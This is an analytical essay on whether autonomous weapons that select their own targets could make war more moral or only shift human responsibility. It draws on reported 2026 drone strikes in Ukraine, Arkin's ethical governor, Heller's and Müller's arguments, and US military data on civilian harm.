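# Can automating lethal decisions make war more moral, or does it only move human responsibility?

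## What automating a decision to kill means

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition depends only on what the weapon does, so a remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its pilot makes every decision about targets. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence (AI), as A News notes in an explainer. For example, Israel's Harpy, which is older than the image-recognition software now found in drones, circles over an area and dives onto any radar whose signal matches a stored list.

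Some roboticists, lawyers and philosophers think that weapons that automate the decision to kill could spare civilians whom frightened, tired or vengeful soldiers now kill. Critics reply that software doesn't make decisions in the moral sense, so responsibility only moves to the people who design, approve and command it. Others think people should keep the decision even if machines would decide better. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to these weapons. States have argued for over a decade about adding rules specific to them, and in November 2026 a conference in Geneva gave a group of governmental experts two more years to work on the issue.

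For a long time, the debate relied largely on hypothetical machines and one doubtful case. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* notes that nobody confirmed a death. In the summer of 2026, journalists reported two fuller cases, both from the war in Ukraine.

### The steps of an attack

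Killing someone with a modern weapon takes several steps. A person or machine has to find an object (a warm shape in a tree line), identify it (a military truck), choose it over other objects within reach, approve the strike, carry it out, and assess the result. In practice the steps overlap and repeat, but engineers can still automate some and leave others to people.

In the oldest arrangement, a person picks the target and software steers a guided weapon into it. Most of the AI in the drones over Ukraine works this way. The operator marks a vehicle, and machine vision keeps the drone locked on to it during the final approach, when jamming may cut the radio link.

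A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve or reject. It automates the early steps of an attack and may have no connection to the weapon itself. It makes targeting faster. US Central Command claimed that it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran in early 2026, and Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* partly credits AI-assisted systems. That is about one target every 86 seconds on average, though several people can approve strikes at once and planners can prepare the first day's list beforehand.

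A supervised autonomous weapon finds, picks and fires at targets without a person approving each one, but a person watches and can stop it. For example, a crew member supervises a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. With an unsupervised weapon, nobody can step in after launch.

| Step | Guided weapon aimed by a person | Decision-support system | Supervised autonomous weapon | Unsupervised autonomous weapon |
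|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Person | Software | Software | Software |
| Identifying | Person | Software suggests, person checks | Software | Software |
| Choosing | Person | Software ranks, person picks | Software | Software, within limits that people set |
| Approving | Person, for this target | Person, for this target | Person sets limits in advance and can stop an attack | Person, before launch, for a kind of target in an area |
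| Striking | Software steers | Any weapon, often with a crew | Software | Software |
| Assessing | Person | Person, often with software | Person | People, afterwards, if they can reach or see the place |

Even with an unsupervised weapon, somebody approves the attack. They approve it earlier and in broader terms, specifying a type of object, a place and a period of time rather than a particular truck on a particular road at that moment. As a result, according to A News, the operator (the person who launches or supervises the weapon) may not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where.

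Words like "select" and "choose" are shorthand here. The software in such a drone compares camera images with patterns it learned in training and steers the drone towards a match. Part of the dispute is whether this counts as a decision in any morally relevant sense.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dropped towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than twenty kilometres from the front. It hit the wall of a building next to the station and exploded near people who were sheltering there. The first official count, in RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), was two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* names the dead: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii,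 48.

Russian drones had struck Ukrainian cities thousands of times before, but the software on this one was to choose the exact object to hit. The New York Times reported this on 24 August in an investigation based on the work of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the findings. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap type that resembles a small model aeroplane, and it flew in a group of about six. Before launch, its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Somebody had also loaded images of the terrain so that it could hold its course, and had trained its software to recognise certain kinds of object. People therefore chose the district, the address and the category of target, and left the software to choose which object at that address to hit, probably a propane tank, and from what approach.

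Investigators concluded that no pilot was flying the drone partly because the drones in its group carried cameras but no antenna for a link to an operator, and none was transmitting. But as Rzeczpospolita points out, a drone without an antenna might be following a preprogrammed route, with no ability to pick a target. Better evidence that software picked the target came from the Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers found inside, which cost a few hundred dollars and which Nvidia sells to students and start-ups, though not in Russia. The memory was not encrypted, and the experts who read the code said it showed which objects the system could recognise and attack, including propane tanks. The claim that software picked the target depends on their reading of the code.

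The findings call for some caution because nearly all of them come from officials and experts of a country at war with Russia. The published article also did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people, though reporters saw and photographed two others that had failed to explode. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said that if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting system.

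The identification does have some support from before the strike. Three days earlier, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) relayed a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, that Russia was sending large numbers of autonomous Molniyas at the city. Three days after the strike, *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) described an intercepted Molniya with a camera, a computer and no control antenna. Beskrestnov had noticed a separate circuit that would blow up the drone if anyone opened its top cover, which may help explain why intact examples are valuable. Because he is also a government source, these reports support the identification more through their timing than through their independence.

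On these accounts, the drone failed to get round a building; the software did not mistake a student for a soldier or a propane tank. Three people died because somebody sent explosives to a petrol station in an inhabited city and the drone hit a wall on the way, with no pilot who could have pulled it up or called it off. A piloted drone might have crashed in the same place. Without knowing how many such drones flew or what they hit, we can learn almost nothing from this one strike about whether autonomous weapons kill more civilians than piloted ones.

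Two Ukrainians described the case in nearly opposite terms. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the Times that machines were now making the decision to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a pre-programmed tool that someone had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. They disagree mainly about whether to call what the drone does a decision, rather than about its hardware, and much of the moral argument about autonomous weapons is over the same question.

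### The reported test near Bakhmut

The other case is older and much less certain. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that about two years earlier Ukraine had tried out drones that killed Russian soldiers with no human involvement after launch. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company, Aero Center, made the drones. He gave it at a press event that a Ukrainian embassy had organised.

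By his account, which Glavcom retells, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. There they switched to what he called Terminator mode and attacked whatever their recognition software detected within a set area. The operators had no video and could not intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones flown in afterwards showed several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

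No recording of the attack exists, so the evidence for what the software did is an inspection of the aftermath and the account of Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the story as a manufacturer's claim, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) qualifies it with "if confirmed". Kokhanovskyy said that the army had not used the method widely, because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. His next product, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, still needs a person at the last step, according to a June article in Small Wars Journal (2026).

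If the account is true, the test went further than the strike on Zaporizhzhia because its intended targets were people, while the Molniya was looking for tanks of gas. But the test took place over a battlefield, where the people who drew the search area could have had better reason to expect only soldiers. Homeland Security Newswire notes that neither weapon continues to learn from what it encounters in combat.

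Russia and Ukraine are both still experimenting with autonomous drones. Ukrainian officials say Russia has tested them on Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine runs its own trials in occupied Crimea. According to Digital Trends, these target fuel stores and military equipment. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the trials had killed no civilians.

### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law limits what an attack may do, whether a person or a program aimed the weapon. Three of its rules come up constantly in the debate.

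*Distinction* is the rule that only combatants and military objects may be attacked, never civilians as such. A soldier may fire on an enemy gun crew but not on the farmer in the next field, even if the farmer cheers the crew on.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Suppose a sniper is shooting from the roof of a block of flats with forty residents inside. The sniper is a lawful target, but bringing down the building would still break the rule, because the harm the commander can expect to the residents is excessive compared with the advantage of stopping one sniper.

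Those who plan or decide on an attack must take *precautions*, which means doing what is feasible to verify targets and limit civilian harm. For example, before bombing an ammunition store, planners check recent images to see that it still holds ammunition. If its civilian workers go home at six, the planners schedule the attack for night.

The rule of distinction bears mainly on identifying the target, which image recognition can at least attempt. The rule of proportionality requires someone to weigh unlike things, lives and military advantage, and to know roughly who is near the target at the moment of the strike. In Zaporizhzhia, much of this depended on decisions made before take-off. A petrol station is normally a civilian object but can become a military one if an army fuels its vehicles there, and the people who entered the address had to judge which it was. A detector for propane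 tanks does not count the people standing beside them. If the drone had only that detector, its operators or their commander (the person who authorises an attack and sets its limits) had to make any estimate of civilian harm, and that estimate had to remain valid for whoever was buying fuel when the drone arrived.

### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsibility" causes a lot of confusion in this debate because it has at least five uses. A road accident illustrates the differences between them. Suppose the brake pipe of a city bus corrodes and bursts, and the bus runs down a pedestrian.

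The burst pipe was responsible for the death in the sense that it *caused* it, though nobody blames the pipe. The garage's mechanic was responsible for the brakes in the sense that he had a *duty* to inspect them, even on days when nothing went wrong. The company's transport manager is responsible in the sense that she is *accountable*. She has to appear at the inquiry, explain how the firm maintains its buses and face the consequences, even if she did her own job perfectly.

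Moral responsibility means being rightly open to *blame* or praise. The mechanic deserves blame if he signed the inspection sheet without looking under the bus, and the manager deserves some too if she gave him thirty buses to inspect in one afternoon. *Criminal liability* depends instead on the statute and on what a prosecutor can prove. The mechanic may deserve blame but go free for lack of evidence, and in some legal systems the company may be guilty of running an unsafe vehicle even though nobody in it was at fault.

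A drone can be responsible for deaths in the sense that it causes them, as a faulty brake pipe can, but it cannot appear at an inquiry or serve a sentence. People disagree about who should do so in its place, partly because those who approved the attack approved it only in general terms. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators in the Zaporizhzhia case "selected a target category, not a victim".

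### Outcomes, responsibility, authority

People who argue about whether autonomous weapons can make war more moral are often answering different questions. The question of outcomes is whether armies that use these weapons would wrongly kill fewer people than armies that rely on soldiers. The question of responsibility is who deserves the blame when such a weapon kills wrongly, and who has to explain the killing and face the consequences. The question of authority is who has the standing to decide to use lethal force, and whether that person may leave any of the decision to a machine.

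Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. An army might halve the number of civilians it kills and still be unable to name anyone who answers for the remaining deaths. A Russian officer could take full blame for the deaths at the petrol station, which would settle who answers for them, but it would still be fair to ask whether he had any right to leave the final choice to a camera and a computer worth a few hundred dollars.

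## The argument that machines could fight more ethically than soldiers

People who defend autonomous weapons on moral grounds mostly argue that armies using them could wrongly kill fewer people. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this argument. From 2006, the US Army Research Office funded his research on how software might keep an armed robot within the laws of war. He published a book on the work in 2009 and a short statement of the moral argument in 2010.

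### Arkin's argument

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers break the laws of war, and they have gone on doing so despite treaties and training.
2. Known human causes, such as fear, anger and the wish for revenge, explain much of this.
3. Engineers can build machines that lack those causes.
4. A machine need not be perfect to be an improvement. It only has to keep to the laws of war better than soldiers do in comparable circumstances.
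5. So if engineers can build such a machine, it would save civilian lives, and the attempt is worth making.

Arkin also assumes that wars will continue and that armies will deploy autonomous weapons. He therefore compares a carefully designed robot with a soldier under fire, or with a carelessly designed robot, but never with peace. He says he hopes nobody will ever need such machines.

Arkin's conclusion about research was conditional, and in 2013 he added a stronger one with the same condition. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* suggested that if robots turned out to obey the law better than soldiers, armies might have a moral duty to use them. Arkin compared this to the position of Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, on using precision-guided munitions in cities. The group was also calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which he thought was odd before anybody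 had found out whether they could protect civilians. But he accepts some restraint, and in a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he told campaigners that they would do better to ask for a moratorium.

Not everyone accepts "better than soldiers" as the right standard, and some of the evidence comes from Arkin himself. As part of the Army project, his group ran an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 66% of participants wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and more than half found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. Participants gave these answers even though the typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a good opinion of robots.

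### What troops in Iraq reported

Arkin relies heavily on a US Army survey for evidence that soldiers break the rules. The Army had been assessing the mental health of its troops in Iraq since 2003, and the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) was the first to ask them about ethics. According to the Army's press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006 and also held group discussions.

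About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging Iraqi property, when it wasn't necessary. Such admissions were almost twice as common among troops who were very angry, had been through heavy fighting or showed signs of mental illness. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed, either to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents. Arkin quotes several more answers from the team's report:

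| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The exact figures are uncertain. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 581 of 1,320 soldiers, or 44%, said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, while Arkin's figure implies about 55%. It also reports that 13% of soldiers admitted to needless property damage alone, which is hard to reconcile with 10% of soldiers and Marines for damage and violence combined. Perhaps the two sources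 handled blank answers differently. The general picture is more reliable than the exact figures, because the Army got similar results when it asked 2,195 soldiers the same questions in 2007. In that survey, 41% said they would report a killing or injury and 14% admitted to damaging property.

The survey records only what troops are willing to say. Soldiers may hide misconduct even on an anonymous form, so the true rates could be higher. The questions about reporting comrades ask what a soldier would do, and someone who says he would report a comrade may not do so when a friend has done the shooting. The published list of misconduct ranges from insults to kicks and broken property, but doesn't include killing a civilian. This is a serious limitation for Arkin's purposes, because the survey gives no rate of unlawful killing to compare with a robot's.

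Changes in survey answers are also hard to interpret. Warner and colleagues surveyed one brigade before and after a 60-to-90-minute course in battlefield ethics that used clips from war films. Reports of needless property damage fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share of soldiers willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 59%. The soldiers may have behaved better or learned which answers their officers wanted, and probably both happened to some extent.

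The link between anger and misconduct supports Arkin's claim about human causes, but it doesn't prove that anger caused the misconduct. Heavy fighting makes people angry and also gives them more opportunities to hurt somebody. When Warner and colleagues analysed several factors together, the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct best, and post-traumatic stress disorder was no longer a significant predictor once they accounted for combat.

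Arkin also cites an older study of American veterans of Vietnam. It found that every man who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants, as had a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat. The pattern is similar, though the figures don't separate witnesses from those who took part.

### What a robot could do without

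Arkin takes eleven explanations for war crimes from earlier writers. Several are states of mind, such as a desire for revenge after heavy losses, frustration, or pleasure in the power of killing. Others concern the army or the war, such as unclear orders, a high turnover of commanders, pressure to produce a large body count, or an enemy who is hard to tell from a civilian. A robot would not want revenge, but it could still receive unclear orders. Whether removing the human causes would be enough is a separate dispute.

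Arkin claims six advantages for robots, the first being that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. When a car comes too fast towards a soldier at a checkpoint, he has a few seconds to work out whether the driver is a bomber or someone with bad brakes. If he waits and the driver is a bomber, he dies. A commander can order a robot to wait, because a wrong guess would destroy a machine instead of killing a soldier. Arkin calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. The advantage is greatest when the robot is alone, since waiting would also risk the lives of any soldiers nearby.

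A second advantage is that robots need not feel fear or anger, or suffer from what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, the habit of people under stress of fitting new information to what they already expect. Arkin gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Researchers think scenario fulfilment was partly to blame.

Two more of his advantages involve information. Robots could carry sensors that no soldier has, including radar that sees through walls and instruments that pick up sound and ground vibration. Before firing, they could also combine reports from many sources much faster than a person can. Robots lack anger by default, but to benefit from this extra information, they would need someone to invent software that can tell a farmer carrying a spade from a fighter carrying a rifle.

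The last advantage is that a robot working alongside soldiers could watch them and report what they did. That matters because roughly half the troops in the survey would not commit to reporting a comrade, even for hurting or killing an innocent person. Arkin thinks the robot's presence alone might prevent some crimes. He may well be right, but the benefit comes from having a witness, and an unarmed robot or a camera on every helmet could provide much of it without a machine that selects targets.

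### The ethical governor

A robot that feels no anger still needs a way to tell whom it may shoot. Arkin's group designed a program for this and called it the ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running within safe limits. The program sits between the software that proposes actions and the controls that carry them out, so no proposed use of lethal force reaches the weapon unless the governor permits it.

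Take an invented case. A robot aircraft is searching farmland for rocket launchers, carrying one bomb and one small missile. It detects a launcher on the back of a truck, parked under trees. There is a farmhouse nearby and a monastery 400 metres away. The control software proposes to drop the bomb, and the governor then works through these steps:

1. It checks that someone has authorised lethal force for this mission, that there is a military need, and that a person has accepted responsibility. Suppose all this is in order.
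2. It compares the certainty of the identification with a threshold that people set before the mission. The recognition software gives a score of 0.94 for "rocket launcher" and the threshold is 0.90, so the check continues. With a score of 0.85 the aircraft would have to hold fire, though it could circle for a better look.
3. It turns the sensor data, maps and mission details into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
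4. It tests these statements against a list of prohibitions. One prohibition in the prototype forbids attacks on targets close to a cultural landmark. If "close" means within 150 metres, the monastery doesn't block the strike. A single prohibition that applied would.
5. It looks for an obligation to fire. The absence of a prohibition isn't enough, and at least one rule for the mission must positively require the attack. Here the orders are to destroy any launcher in the area.
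6. It estimates the harm, and picks a weapon and a point from which to release it.

Suppose the commander will accept at most 0.5 expected civilian deaths for a target of this value, and the governor comes up with the following estimates:

| Weapon | Released from | Expected civilian deaths | Breaks a prohibition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | North | 2.0 | No |
| Bomb | East | 1.5 | Yes, it endangers the monastery |
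| Missile | North | 0.6 | No |
| Missile | West | 0.2 | No |

The governor starts with the most effective weapon, the bomb. It rejects a release from the east because of the monastery, and one from the north because the bomb would do too much harm. It then evaluates the missile, calculates an expected harm of 0.2 for a release from the west, and permits that strike instead of the one the control software proposed. If neither weapon had passed, it would have vetoed the attack.

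Let λ be the certainty of the identification and τ the threshold it must meet. Let H(w, x) be the expected harm from weapon w released at point x, and M the most harm people will accept for this target. The governor permits a strike only if λ ≥ τ, at least one obligation applies, and some pair (w, x) breaks no prohibition and has H(w, x) ≤ M.

The group's published procedure stops searching at the first weapon with an acceptable result. If the bomb from the north had come out at 0.4, the governor would have chosen it without evaluating the missile, which endangers half as many people. The duty to take precautions arguably requires using the missile in that case, if it would achieve the objective. A programmer could fix this in an afternoon, but it shows that somebody has to choose how to translate a legal rule into code, and that the choice can lead to more deaths.

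Suppose an ambulance pulls up beside the launcher before the aircraft fires. The statement about a medical facility becomes true, a prohibition applies, and the governor blocks the strike and informs the operator which rule it would have broken. If the launcher's crew surrender, the procedure reclassifies them as noncombatants and alerts friendly troops to take them prisoner. But the governor relies entirely on the statements that the sensors and recognition software supply. If mud covers the ambulance's red cross and the software registers an ordinary van, no prohibition applies and the aircraft fires. People chose the figures of 0.90, 150 metres and 0.5 deaths, and the governor does not assess whether they are sensible. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that applies them is acting morally at all.

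The group built a working prototype of the governor and tested it in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. It also built a prototype of a companion program that advises an operator about his responsibility before the mission begins. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) calls this program a responsibility advisor. The group also demonstrated a component that imitates guilt and is meant to change the robot's behaviour after a violation.

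This work left the hardest part of the problem open. The group assumed that other researchers would eventually find ways to identify targets accurately in battle. In a simulation, a programmer can tell the robot that the shape under the trees is a launcher. The group also had not yet settled how the governor would combine the robot's own observations with outside intelligence. Arkin described the work as "baby-steps", listed the recognition of wounded and surrendering fighters among the unsolved problems, and expected success "not soon and not easily". The Army also told him little about its plans. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he told Hyman, a technology journalist.

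Arkin's claim about the future is narrower than his critics sometimes suggest. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier to a robot that obeys the laws of war better than soldiers do, but he expects this only in limited situations, with robots working alongside soldiers, and in wars between states. He doesn't offer it as a near-term answer for counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians. The Iraq survey is awkward evidence for his case because it documents soldiers' failures in a counterinsurgency, the kind of war where he expects robots to take longest to help.

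### Heller: soldiers as psychologists find them

Arkin is mainly concerned with soldiers who commit atrocities. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller puts more emphasis on soldiers who try to obey the law but still kill the wrong person. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, keeps anger and fear out of his decisions, and always does what he has decided to do. Real soldiers, according to decades of psychological research, have biases and physical limits that distort their decisions, most of all when they are in danger and unsure what is happening.

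Heller sorts these limits into cognitive biases, physiological limits, the constraints of the situation, negative emotions and social biases. For example, a lookout who is tired at the end of a sixteen-hour watch might have heard that the enemy will come from the east. If he then sees a man there in poor light, carrying something long, he may shoot a shepherd while sincerely trying to follow the rules. Better discipline would not help much, because he isn't breaking any rule on purpose.

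Heller also thinks critics overestimate how much human understanding the law requires. They say, for instance, that a soldier must read people's intentions to tell fighters from civilians. Heller argues that the law requires this less often than critics suppose, and that when it does, people are worse at it than critics think. If he is right, a machine would not need a human-like mind to comply with the law.

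A soldier can decide out of mercy not to shoot a frightened teenager whom the law would let him kill, but a machine can't feel pity. Heller replies that the law doesn't depend on compassion, that compassion can have bad results in combat as well as good ones, and that stress and anger do more harm than compassion prevents. The last claim matters most here, but testing it would require knowing how many people soldiers have spared out of pity. Nobody has that count, partly because a decision not to shoot leaves no record.

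Heller therefore concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever have or will. He relies on the rapid improvement of sensors and AI, and he goes further than Arkin, who made his case for research conditional on a hope and thought the whole project might fail. Psychologists have measured how tired and frightened people make decisions, but nobody has comparable measurements for the machines Heller has in mind, because those machines don't exist yet. His criticism of the ideal soldier is still valid, but comparing real soldiers with an ideal robot would be equally mistaken.

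Heller concedes that weapons that spare a country's soldiers make it easier for a democracy to go to war. He thinks critics who raise this objection understate the problem, because weapons that also spared foreign civilians would remove another reason to hold back. He answers that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. That is true, but it leaves open whether the wars that become easier to start would kill more people than the weapons save.

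### Müller: suffering overall

In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2016) tries to weigh those effects against each other. He first argues that autonomous weapons pose no special problem for the law or for holding people responsible, then asks whether they would reduce suffering in the long run.

Some of his reasons for thinking so are close to Arkin's. Robots don't rape, and they don't get angry or afraid. They can let the other side fire first. They also record what they do, which makes war crimes easier to prove and so perhaps rarer, and they keep their own side's soldiers out of danger. He adds that robots commit no intentional war crimes "unless programmed to do so". That is a large exception, since a government that wants to massacre civilians would find a robot more obedient than a conscript.

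Müller also lists counterarguments. Robots have little common sense, so they will make errors and carry out unlawful orders. Commanders may find it easier to order killing when a machine does it. If fewer soldiers die, governments may start more wars or prolong small ones.

His overall verdict depends on a trade-off between the average suffering in each war and the number of wars. Expected suffering is the product of the two. He gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. If autonomous weapons reduced the suffering per war by 20%, a 25% increase in the number of wars would cancel the gain, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If they halved the suffering per war, the number of wars would have to double to cancel it. In general, if suffering per war falls by a fraction c, the gain disappears when the number of wars rises by c/(1 − c).

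Müller expects autonomous weapons to do more good than harm overall. He admits that they would make wars more likely at first, but he thinks this effect will fade as the other side acquires them too, as with any new weapon that lets one army strike from safety. He also thinks they would make war only slightly more likely than remote-controlled drones already do. The claim that the effect will fade is the weaker of the two. When both sides have robots, neither can attack in perfect safety, but both governments can still fight while losing fewer of their own soldiers, which was one of the reasons for expecting more wars.

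Müller's argument requires less capable technology than Heller's. In 2016, he expected weapons to have significant autonomy in selecting and attacking targets within a decade, and the reports from Ukraine suggest he was about right. He thought that recognising tanks and submarines would be fairly easy, but that telling an individual fighter from a civilian would stay very difficult for some time. Until then, a commander could meet much of the law's requirements by choosing where to release the weapon, for example over a stretch of ocean where he has good reason to expect only enemy warships. The commander would have assessed proportionality before the release, and the machine would then need to recognise a ship.

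His optimism rests just as much on assumptions about politics. He wants binding technical standards for distinction and proportionality, and wants it to be a war crime to manufacture or distribute weapons that don't meet them. He expected the United States, China and Russia to get autonomous weapons first, and wrote that if the weapons became cheap and easy to obtain or make, "the consequences would certainly be bad". The cheap minicomputers in the drones over Zaporizhzhia suggest that such weapons may already be reaching that point.

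## Whether human failure on the battlefield supports a technical remedy

Arkin and Heller both start from evidence that soldiers fail, and much of that evidence is good, but concluding that machines are the remedy takes several more steps. Suppose a hospital finds that tired nurses sometimes give patients the wrong dose. It could buy a machine that gives the doses, but it could also shorten the nurses' shifts or have a computer check each dose before a nurse gives it. The machine is the best choice only if tiredness causes most of the errors, the machine doesn't make many new ones, and the other remedies work less well. Even then, patients gain little if the hospital starts rushing three times as many of them through treatment.

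Someone who concludes from soldiers' failures that armies should automate the decision to kill is likewise assuming that:

1. Civilians die mainly because of failings that machines lack, such as fear, anger and fatigue.
2. Machines don't add failings of their own that are just as bad.
3. Better training, stricter rules, or a machine that advises a person would not do as well.
4. Armies would use the gain in accuracy to spare civilians, and not to strike more often.

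The wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Iran provide some evidence on each of these.

### What kills civilians

Larry Lewis, who spent years analysing civilian harm for the US military, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. His report for CNA (2018), an American research organisation, uses the term for attacks on civilians whom troops mistook for fighters. Most of the other casualties were collateral damage, in which an attack on a real military target also hurt people nearby. Lawfare gives the same proportion from a study of more than 2,000 incidents, but it counts incidents rather than casualties, and one incident can involve a single casualty or dozens.

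Two of Lewis's cases show how such mistakes happen. In May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Fighters had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. The soldiers took the four for men because none wore a headscarf, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It hit five girls, one more than the soldiers had counted, killing one and wounding four. The girls, aged 6 to 17, were cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass.

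In Uruzgan province in February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched two cars, later joined by a pickup truck, for about three and a half hours. The crew assumed that the vehicles carried fighters on their way to attack American troops, even though the vehicles had driven away and were some twelve kilometres from the troops. Analysts watching the same video from elsewhere told the crew that the group included children, but the crew did not tell the troops who had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles until the pilots saw people running out in the bright colours that Afghan women wear. The attack killed or injured 23 civilians.

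Nobody in these accounts appears to have acted out of hatred or revenge. The accounts are closer to Heller's picture of soldiers who kill the wrong person while trying to obey the law than to Arkin's concern with atrocities. But Lewis was studying mistakes, and soldiers who murder civilians have strong reason to hide it, so we can't use his figures to estimate how common atrocities were.

A machine might not have done better in either case. The soldiers in Kunar expected an attack and saw what they expected. A robot has no life to protect, so its commander could have ordered it to keep watching, which might have revealed that the people were cutting grass. But recognition software would have worked from the same distant shapes, including a long metal object on somebody's back. In Uruzgan, people had already recognised the children, but the information did not reach the troops. Better communications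 could fix that without automating any decision.

Arkin's argument is stronger for the checkpoints and roads of Iraq, where soldiers shot at cars that came too close. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff's Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis division, reports that such shootings were the main way American forces harmed civilians during the insurgency. They caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. A robot that could risk holding its fire, as Arkin proposes, might have spared many of these people.

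*The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* separates collateral deaths that a commander foresees and accepts as proportionate from those that happen because nobody knew the civilians were there. Better sensors could reduce deaths of the second kind. In the Kabul strike of August 2021, the military didn't see children who were outside the frame of the drone's video (RAND, *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror*, 2022). But when the rules allow a commander to accept ten civilian deaths for a target, a robot under the same rules may drop the same bomb. Arkin's ethical governor would not be more cautious than people, because they set its limit on expected harm.

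Forces that aren't trying to spare civilians also kill many of them. Type Investigations' *America's Afghan Victims* (2013) cites UN figures that attribute 55% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan in 2008 to the Taliban and other insurgents, and about 80% a few years later. These groups planted bombs along roads and in markets and assassinated officials. More careful American weapons would have prevented almost none of these deaths, and groups that bomb markets have little reason to use weapons designed to avoid such attacks.

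Human failings that machines lack therefore explain only some of the deaths. Their share may be large at checkpoints but is much smaller across a whole war.

### Errors that machines add

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy jets were flying back from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An American early-warning aircraft was tracking them as friendly, but the software of a Patriot air-defence battery classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile about to land in the area the battery was defending. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without checking the available information about the track. A few seconds later the system fired automatically, and the missile killed the pilot.

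Lewis, who describes this incident in his CNA report, blames several human errors as well as the software, and notes that the Patriot was automatic rather than autonomous in his sense. Still, the sequence began when the system misclassified a friendly jet as a ballistic missile. A frightened gunner might fire at a friendly jet, but would be unlikely to mistake it for a missile. The error also occurred in air defence, which Lewis considers one of the easier settings for autonomous weapons because civilians are rare there and military aircraft are comparatively easy to recognise.

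Software errors also spread differently from human errors. A soldier who mistakes farmers with long tools for fighters endangers the people he meets, but if an army loads the same mistake into 5,000 drones, it endangers everyone any of them meets. However, engineers who find the mistake can correct all 5,000 drones with one update, which isn't possible with 5,000 soldiers.

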